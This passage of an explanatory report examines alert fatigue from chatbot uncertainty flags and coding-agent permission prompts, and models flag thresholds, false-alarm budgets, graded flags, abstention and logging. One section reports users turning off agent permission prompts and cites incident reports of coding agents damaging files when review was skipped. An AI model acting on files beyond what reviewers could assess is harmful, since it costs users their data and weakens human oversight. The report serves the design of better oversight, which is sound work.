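The disclaimer lowered people's ratings of the wrong answers but not of the correct ones. It was the same on every answer, so people can't have used it to work out which ones to doubt. It probably made them read more carefully, but they still missed most of the subtle fabrications. The disclaimer did not make them less willing to like or share wrong answers.

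Only the hedge made people reject correct answers, but that doesn't show that the disclaimer is better, because the two experiments measured different things. Nahar and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 5, while Kim, Liao and colleagues made people answer yes or no. The fabrications were also deliberate. In one, the researchers had the model change "white" in a correct answer to "a brilliant shade of neon green", which is easier to spot than most chatbot errors.

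Participants typically finished in 16 minutes and had to rate the accuracy of every answer, so they had a reason to think about the disclaimer. The results don't show whether people still notice a disclaimer in a chatbot they have used every day for a year. Villavicencio and colleagues asked people why they checked answers, and they quote reasons other than disclaimers, such as past chatbot mistakes and broken links.

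### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that can run commands and change files on a computer. Many ask for permission first, so their users get far more practice at dismissing warnings than the participants in any of these experiments did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

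Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with override rates in hospitals, a high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because most of the commands are probably safe.

Claude Code users are more selective about plans than about routine commands, rejecting 39% of the plans they are asked to approve. This suggests that they don't approve everything automatically, but people can reject a plan just because they would prefer a different one. They have less reason to do that with a routine command.

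Anthropic also reports an experiment that measures missed warnings directly. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. It never ran, whatever they chose.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the first dangerous command comes after 50 harmless prompts, the prompts have had a precision of 1 in 51, or about 2%. Most uncertainty flags are more precise than that, though a weak detector could come close if a chatbot were wrong only 2% of the time.

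This is the best available evidence that people using AI tools become less responsive to repeated warnings. It has several weaknesses:

- Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review prompts poorly.
- The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose from a bad command.
- Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest, part of the drop would be a difference between people.
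- Even early in a session, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Most of the failures therefore can't be due to fatigue that built up during the session, although some testers may have brought the habit with them from their jobs.

The cause of the drop is also unclear. Testers who read the earlier prompts could have learned that those prompts were harmless, which would be learned discounting. Others may have stopped noticing what the prompts said, or become tired. Nobody learned from the consequences of approving the dangerous command, since it never ran and each tester saw only one.

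Some users switch permission prompts off instead of ignoring them. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with coding agents and files, and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information to judge the risk. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Because the sample includes only reports of problems, it can't show how often skipping the prompts is harmless.

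Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when rushed. The researchers warn that repeated approval may therefore come from habit or fatigue instead of growing trust.

Figures for permission prompts are hard to apply to uncertainty flags because the two work differently. A prompt stops the work until the user responds, so people have a strong reason to click quickly. A flag lets them keep reading, which makes it less annoying but easier to overlook. Ordinary prompts also appear because of the type of command, even if the agent has no particular reason to think it is dangerous, so they are closer to a standing disclaimer than to a flag on doubtful answers. A selective flag might hold people's attention for longer, but if five in six flags are false, users may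 not see much difference between it and a disclaimer.

### The missing experiment

An experiment on alert fatigue from uncertainty flags would have to last for weeks and include mostly correct answers. It would also have to separate the effect of false flags from the effect of seeing many flags. This is hard because, by Bayes' rule, researchers can't change the flags' precision without also changing recall, the flagging rate or the base rate of error.

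A good study would compare several groups of paid participants who use a chatbot for office work, with 20 answers per working day for eight weeks. The researchers would plant harmless errors and choose which answers to flag. The detector would catch 80% of errors in every group. The table gives the numbers for every 100 answers.

| Group | Wrong answers | True flags | False flags | Precision | Feedback on flagged answers | Appearance of flags |
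|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few flags | 5 | 4 | 4 | 50% | Same day | Constant |
| Many flags, half false | 15 | 12 | 12 | 50% | Same day | Constant |
| Many flags, mostly false | 5 | 4 | 20 | 17% | Same day | Constant |
| Mostly false, no feedback | 5 | 4 | 20 | 17% | None until the end | Constant |
| Mostly false, varied | 5 | 4 | 20 | 17% | Same day | Changes often |

In the groups with mostly false flags, each person would see 160 false flags and 32 true ones over the eight weeks. In Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment, each person in the hedging groups saw four hedges in total.

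On the first and last days, everyone would get the same ten flagged answers, five of them wrong, and no feedback. The researchers would record whether people looked up each answer, how long they took and whether they corrected the errors. They would also include a few unflagged errors to find out whether people who had grown tired of flags checked unflagged answers more often or less often.

Each comparison would test a different explanation:

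- If people exposed to mostly false flags responded less than those who saw as many flags but only half of them false, learned discounting would be the likely reason. The second group would also have seen more errors, so the researchers would need to check whether it had become more suspicious of unflagged answers too.
- If the group with few flags responded more than the group with many flags and the same precision, the number of flags would matter by itself. That would point to overload or habituation.
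- If the response fell only when people got feedback, they would have to know that flags were false before they discounted them. If it fell just as much without feedback, habituation or overload would be more likely.
- If changing the flags' appearance kept people responding, that would support habituation, as it did for security warnings.

The experiment would need about 350 participants per group, each contributing one response, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 30% of people checking a flagged answer. Collecting ten responses per person would reduce this number, but by less than a factor of ten, because some people check almost everything and others almost nothing.

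A chatbot company could run a simpler version without planting errors or knowing which answers were wrong. It could randomly assign users a low or high threshold for flags for two months, then give everyone the same threshold for a week. If the users who had seen more flags opened fewer sources during that week, they would probably have developed alert fatigue. The company would miss checks that people made outside the chatbot, so it should also ask a random sample of users, soon after they saw a flag, whether they had looked the answer up elsewhere.

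## How to set flags so that people keep responding

A flag only helps if someone acts on it, so the threshold that flags the most errors may not be the one that helps people catch the most. In a small model, the best threshold depends on how people respond when precision falls.

### A model of errors caught

errors caught = wrong answers × recall × compliance

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and its doubt score has an AUROC of 0.9. The bell-curve formula for converting an AUROC then gives the number of false flags at each level of recall. Suppose also that acting on a true flag always reveals the error. The last three columns show how many errors people would catch under different assumptions about compliance, which is the share of true flags that people act on.

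| Recall | True flags | False flags | Precision | Everyone complies | Compliance = precision | Compliance = √precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 9 | 62% | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 50% | 25 | 33 | 43% | 25 | 11 | 16 |
| 70% | 35 | 94 | 27% | 35 | 10 | 18 |
| 80% | 40 | 158 | 20% | 40 | 8 | 18 |
| 95% | 47.5 | 412 | 10% | 47.5 | 5 | 15 |

If people act on every flag, flagging more answers always catches more errors. But if the share of flags they act on equals the share that are correct (precision), they catch the most errors when the system flags about half of them (50% recall). At that setting, 25 of about 58 flags mark real errors, so people act on 43% of flags and catch about 11 errors. Raising recall to 95% would flag nearly twice as many errors, but people would see about 460 flags and catch only 5 errors.

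The rule that compliance equals precision is an assumption, which roughly fits the average response in some laboratory experiments where people couldn't check alarms. In the chemical plant experiment by Manzey and colleagues, only a few participants at each level of precision responded to some alarms and ignored others, and they mostly responded more often than the rule predicts. They acted on 20% of alarms when 10% were true, 47% when 30% were true, 66% when half were true and 84% when 70% were true. If people responded at these rates, the best recall in the model would be about 65%, and they would catch 15 or 16 errors.

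If compliance falls even more slowly, as the square root of precision, the best recall is a little over 70%. The exact threshold also matters less, because people catch about 18 errors at any recall between 70% and 80%.

A user who weighs the time each check takes against the time it could save would behave differently again. In the earlier example, a 2-minute check that could save 15 minutes was worthwhile if precision was above 13%. A user who followed that rule exactly would act on every flag at 90% recall and catch 45 errors, but would ignore every flag at 95% recall and catch none. Designers who don't know when users will start ignoring flags should therefore set recall well below the level where that might happen.

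Precision alone doesn't determine compliance either. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk report in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that people responded to about 55% of alarms in one experiment and 70% in another, although 43% of the alarms were true in both. So a company would have to measure compliance among its own users.

It would also have to reset the threshold after each upgrade. If the chatbot made only 20 errors in 1,000 answers, and people still acted on flags at a rate equal to the flags' precision, recall at the best threshold would drop to just under 40% and people would catch only about 2 of the 20 errors. Improving the detector would help more than adjusting the threshold. With 50 errors, raising the AUROC to 0.95 could let people catch about 19 instead of 11.

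One experiment supports the model's central prediction, that people can catch more errors with fewer alarms. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) compared a sensitive alarm with one that had a higher threshold. The higher-threshold alarm missed more faults, but the people using it missed fewer than those using the sensitive alarm. They responded to practically every alarm, and 69% of those alarms were true, compared with 43% of the alarms from the sensitive system.

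The experiment had only about 15 people per group, and they couldn't check the alarms. Faults were also common, at 30% of cases, which made high precision easier to reach.

### A fixed budget for false alarms

A designer can decide in advance how many false flags to allow. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called PREWARN. An operator chooses a limit on false alarms, such as 5% of problem-free responses, and runs the detector on responses with known outcomes. The operator then picks the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within the limit, and leaves it fixed when testing the detector on new responses.

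De Negri and colleagues used the method on detectors that warn when a language model is about to get stuck repeating itself. With a 5% false-alarm budget, their trained detectors flagged 4.5% to 5.6% of normal responses in a new test set. On two sources of prompts left out of training, the rate was below 1%, but some detectors gave much less early warning. The different material had made the threshold stricter than intended.

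A budget for factual errors might fail in the opposite direction. For example, when GPT-5.1 checked citations, it produced many more false flags on recent papers. An operator should therefore test the threshold separately on the main kinds of question users ask.

In the 1,000-answer example, a 5% budget allows about 48 false flags and gives 57% recall. That is close to the best setting if compliance equals precision. But if the chatbot improved so that only 2% of its answers were wrong, precision under the same budget would fall from 37% to 19%.

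Budgets also add up when a system gives several kinds of warning. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* describes a simulation of alarms for nine symptoms. An alarm rate of 10% for each symptom put at least one alarm before 35.7% of treatments. The researchers then tried two ways to limit the combined rate to 10%:

- Each symptom got an equal share of the alarms, about 1.1% of treatments. This raised precision but lowered recall.
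- All symptoms used the same threshold, a 41% predicted risk. Precision rose for seven of the nine symptoms, but the system never gave an alarm for anxiety or nausea.

A chatbot with separate detectors for citations, dates and calculations would face the same choice. A single threshold for all three would put flags where errors were most likely, but one kind of error might never get a flag.

People may respond to a larger share of alarms when there are fewer. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 15 participants used default settings for patient monitors and 15 used settings adjusted to the patient's condition. The second group had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them. This doesn't prove that they were more attentive, because someone who only has time to answer 10 alarms will answer a larger share of 20 than of 50.

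### Flags with more than one level

A single kind of flag gives the same warning for an answer that is 15% likely to be wrong as for one that is 90% likely. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed alarms with several levels to show how likely each alarm was to be true. People could then concentrate on the strongest ones.

Wiczorek and colleagues tested the idea with 44 students in a version of the chemical plant simulation. Every system gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, but one group saw a single kind of alert and the others saw two or three levels. The students could not check whether an alert was true.

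| System | Alert | Alerts that were true | Alerts people responded to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Alarm | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Strong | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Two levels | Weak | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Strong | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three levels | Medium | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Three levels | Weak | 18% | 1 of 34 |

The graded alerts reduced unnecessary repairs but did not significantly change the number of faults people missed. The students with three levels almost completely ignored the weakest one, so they were in effect using a simpler alarm with a higher threshold. Zirk and colleagues found that such an alarm worked better than three levels of alert. Wickens and Colcombe also found no benefit from adding a middle level to their cockpit alert.

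Suppose the example chatbot gave a strong flag to the 24 most doubtful answers and a weak flag to the next 173, for a total recall of 80%. About 62% of the strong flags and 14% of the weak ones would mark actual errors. If people responded to each level of flag at a rate equal to its precision, they would catch about 13 errors, compared with 11 for the best single threshold. That is a small gain for three times as many flags, so the weak ones would have to be very unobtrusive. The hospital comparison of severity tiers is encouraging but weak evidence for graded flags.

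### A second check before the flag appears

A second detector could check each answer the first one flags before the user sees the flag. In the example, the first detector at 80% recall flags 40 wrong answers and 158 correct ones. If the second detector confirmed 80% of the true flags and 20% of the false ones, the user would see 32 true flags and about 32 false ones. Precision would rise from 20% to 50%. If the share of flags people acted on equalled the precision, they would catch 16 errors instead of 8.

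This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. If the same unfamiliar names and odd wording misled the second one into confirming half of the false flags, 79 false flags would remain. Precision would be 29%, and people would catch only 9 errors. A second prompt to the same model is therefore less promising than a database lookup or a calculator. The extra check delays answers, but the company has to run it on only about a fifth of them.

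*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) gives an idea of what agreement between checks can achieve. An automatic checker flagged 606 statements in answers about heart treatment, across four arms of an experiment. Of these flags, 284 (47%) marked true errors and 235 (39%) were the checker's mistakes. The rest involved differences between sources or between versions of a guideline.

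The researchers grouped the flags into 160 items and counted how many arms flagged each one. Of the items flagged in all four arms, 56% were true errors, compared with 23% of those flagged in two and 26% of those flagged in only one. But keeping only the items flagged in all four would have discarded 28 of the 59 true errors. Requiring agreement can therefore raise precision, but it lowers recall, and partial agreement may help very little.

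### Saying "I don't know" instead

A chatbot can also withhold a doubtful answer. This prevents the error whether or not the user still responds to flags. But the user can't overrule a mistaken "I don't know" the way they can dismiss a false flag.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that asks a model for its confidence, gives it principles such as telling the truth, and announces a score for each outcome. In the main test, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 point and "I don't know" earned 0.4. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which is more than 0.4 only when *p* is above 70%. A model that maximized its average score would therefore say "I don't know" whenever it was less than 70% sure.

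Whenever the model answered "I don't know", the researchers made it guess to see whether it would have been right. The table shows the results on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about obscure topics.

| Model | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 63.6% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.1% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.5% | 19.5% |

Simply telling a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain had less predictable results. With this instruction, GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its correct ones, and Llama answered almost nothing. For GPT-5 mini, withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence worked slightly better than the full prompt.

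At GPT-5 mini's rates, the example chatbot would withhold 32 of its 50 wrong answers, more than people would catch with flags under either rule for how compliance declines. But it would also withhold 182 correct answers, which many users would not tolerate. They might insist on a guess or switch to another chatbot. These rates come from questions that the model often gets wrong, so they could be quite different in ordinary use.

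Telling a model how its answers will be scored gives only imprecise control over when it answers. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, GPT-5 mini hardly changed its behaviour, although a model that maximised its score would have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. GPT-5 mini was much more sensitive to the reward for saying "I don't know", so a designer would do better to adjust that reward and measure the result.

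### Making flags quicker to check

Quick checks nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect in the chemical plant experiments, so putting evidence beside a flag could let a designer choose higher recall. But checking still takes time from other work. In the groups where at least half of the alarms were false, participants completed about 75 arithmetic tasks when they couldn't check alarms and about 61 when they could. The two figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that checking reduced people's other output by almost a fifth.

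In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate flag for long AI answers. U-Lens ranks the doubtful parts of an answer, explains what might be wrong with each (for example, that a sentence may have confused two locations) and suggests how to check it. They compared it with an interface that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

The 18 participants, all regular chatbot users aged 18 to 26, tried both interfaces on different texts. They had to imagine that they were preparing background material for a teammate and had time to check only five statements.

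| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on correct statements, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |

With U-Lens, people made far fewer unnecessary checks and finished sooner. They may also have become better at deciding whether a statement was wrong, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Their notes to the teammate were better, and 15 of the 18 people said U-Lens reduced their workload.

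Both interfaces gave access to the same Wikipedia pages, but each Wikipedia check took about three minutes with U-Lens and just over four with the other interface. The explanation in U-Lens probably helped people find the relevant passage. If finding an error saves 15 minutes, a three-minute check saves time on average only when more than 20% of flags mark real errors. Showing the passage itself might shorten checks further.

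The study doesn't show whether U-Lens prevents fatigue. People used it on one text and had to make all five checks, so they had no chance to give up. The study also left out texts that were nearly free of errors. In ordinary use, where errors are rarer, even a well-ranked list could consist mostly of correct statements.

Still, the limit of five checks is a useful way to think about flags. Someone with ten minutes to review a report needs to know which few statements to check first. A short ranked list shows this better than a mark on every sentence that has more than a 10% chance of error.

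### The risk of unmarked errors

The main objection to showing fewer flags is that people may treat unflagged answers as verified. At 50% recall, 25 of the example chatbot's 942 unflagged answers (2.7%) are wrong, compared with 2 or 3 of 541 (0.5%) at 95% recall. Someone who checks only flagged answers would miss about ten times as many errors with the higher threshold.

Six of the 18 people who tried U-Lens were concerned that it fragmented their reading, and some said they paid less attention to unmarked text. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". The random hedges in Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment seemed to have a similar effect on trust in unhedged answers.

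When to flag an answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a tip on which month to prune a rose would waste 20 minutes of a gardener's time if it were wrong, and checking it takes 2 minutes. A flag is then worthwhile only if the tip has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. A few unflagged mistakes are acceptable here, because a lower threshold would mostly waste the gardener's time.

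A wrong drug dose could put someone in hospital for a week. Counting only the lost time, a 2-minute check is worthwhile if the chance of error is above about 0.02%. Even at 95% recall, the error rate among the example chatbot's unflagged answers is more than 20 times that threshold, so the patient should check every dose, flagged or not.

For drug doses, it would be better to show the relevant passage from the official drug leaflet every time, or to withhold the number if there is no such passage. People might stop reading a notice to check the dose if it appeared on every answer about doses. If a notice is used, it should at least look different from an ordinary flag, so that someone who has learned to ignore flags on gardening tips doesn't ignore this one too.

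Other researchers favour adapting warnings to the stakes. De Negri and colleagues suggest limiting missed failures instead of false alarms when a miss would be worse, as it might be with harmful content. Mei and colleagues suggest more explanation and stronger oversight for medical and legal tasks, and lighter, optional support for casual ones.

The topic alone is a poor guide to the stakes. Whether a garden berry is safe to eat is a gardening question, but a wrong answer could kill someone. A system that sets thresholds by stakes therefore needs to estimate the consequences of an error, and those estimates will sometimes be wrong. When the consequences are unclear, the safer choice is to treat the question as high-stakes.

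### What to log

The number of flags that users dismiss, like a hospital's override rate, can't show fatigue by itself. *From perception to response*, a review of wearable monitors for hospital patients, recommends treating people's response as an outcome in its own right. It also asks researchers to report the alert settings, how many alerts each patient generates per day, and what staff did about them. For uncertainty flags, an operator should log:

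- **Precision.** Reviewers should check a random sample of flagged answers each month and record how many they checked, how many were wrong and how they decided.
- **Flagging rate.** This should include the share of answers with a flag and the number of flags each user sees per day.
- **Response to true flags over time.** For flagged answers that reviewers found to be wrong, the log should show whether the user opened a source, corrected the answer or asked about it, and how many flags that user had already seen.
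- **Errors without a flag.** Reviewers also need a random sample of unflagged answers to estimate recall. At the example chatbot's 50% recall, they would have to check almost 3,800 unflagged answers to find 100 errors.
- **Changes to the system.** The operator should record the date of every change to the model, the threshold or the appearance of the flag.

The clearest sign of fatigue is a drop in how often users respond to true flags. If they ignore more false flags but still act on the true ones, they may just have become better at telling true flags from false ones. If precision dropped before the response did, learned discounting is a likely cause. If precision stayed the same, habituation or overload is more likely.

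Detecting a drop in the response rate from 40% to 30% requires about 350 true flags in each period. If 20% of flags are true, reviewers would have to check about 1,750 flagged answers per period to find that many. A small company could combine several months of data or concentrate on the topics where errors do the most harm.

The operator should follow the same users over time and count those who switch flags off or leave. If the people most tired of flags leave, the average response to flags among the remaining users could rise even though nobody has become more attentive.
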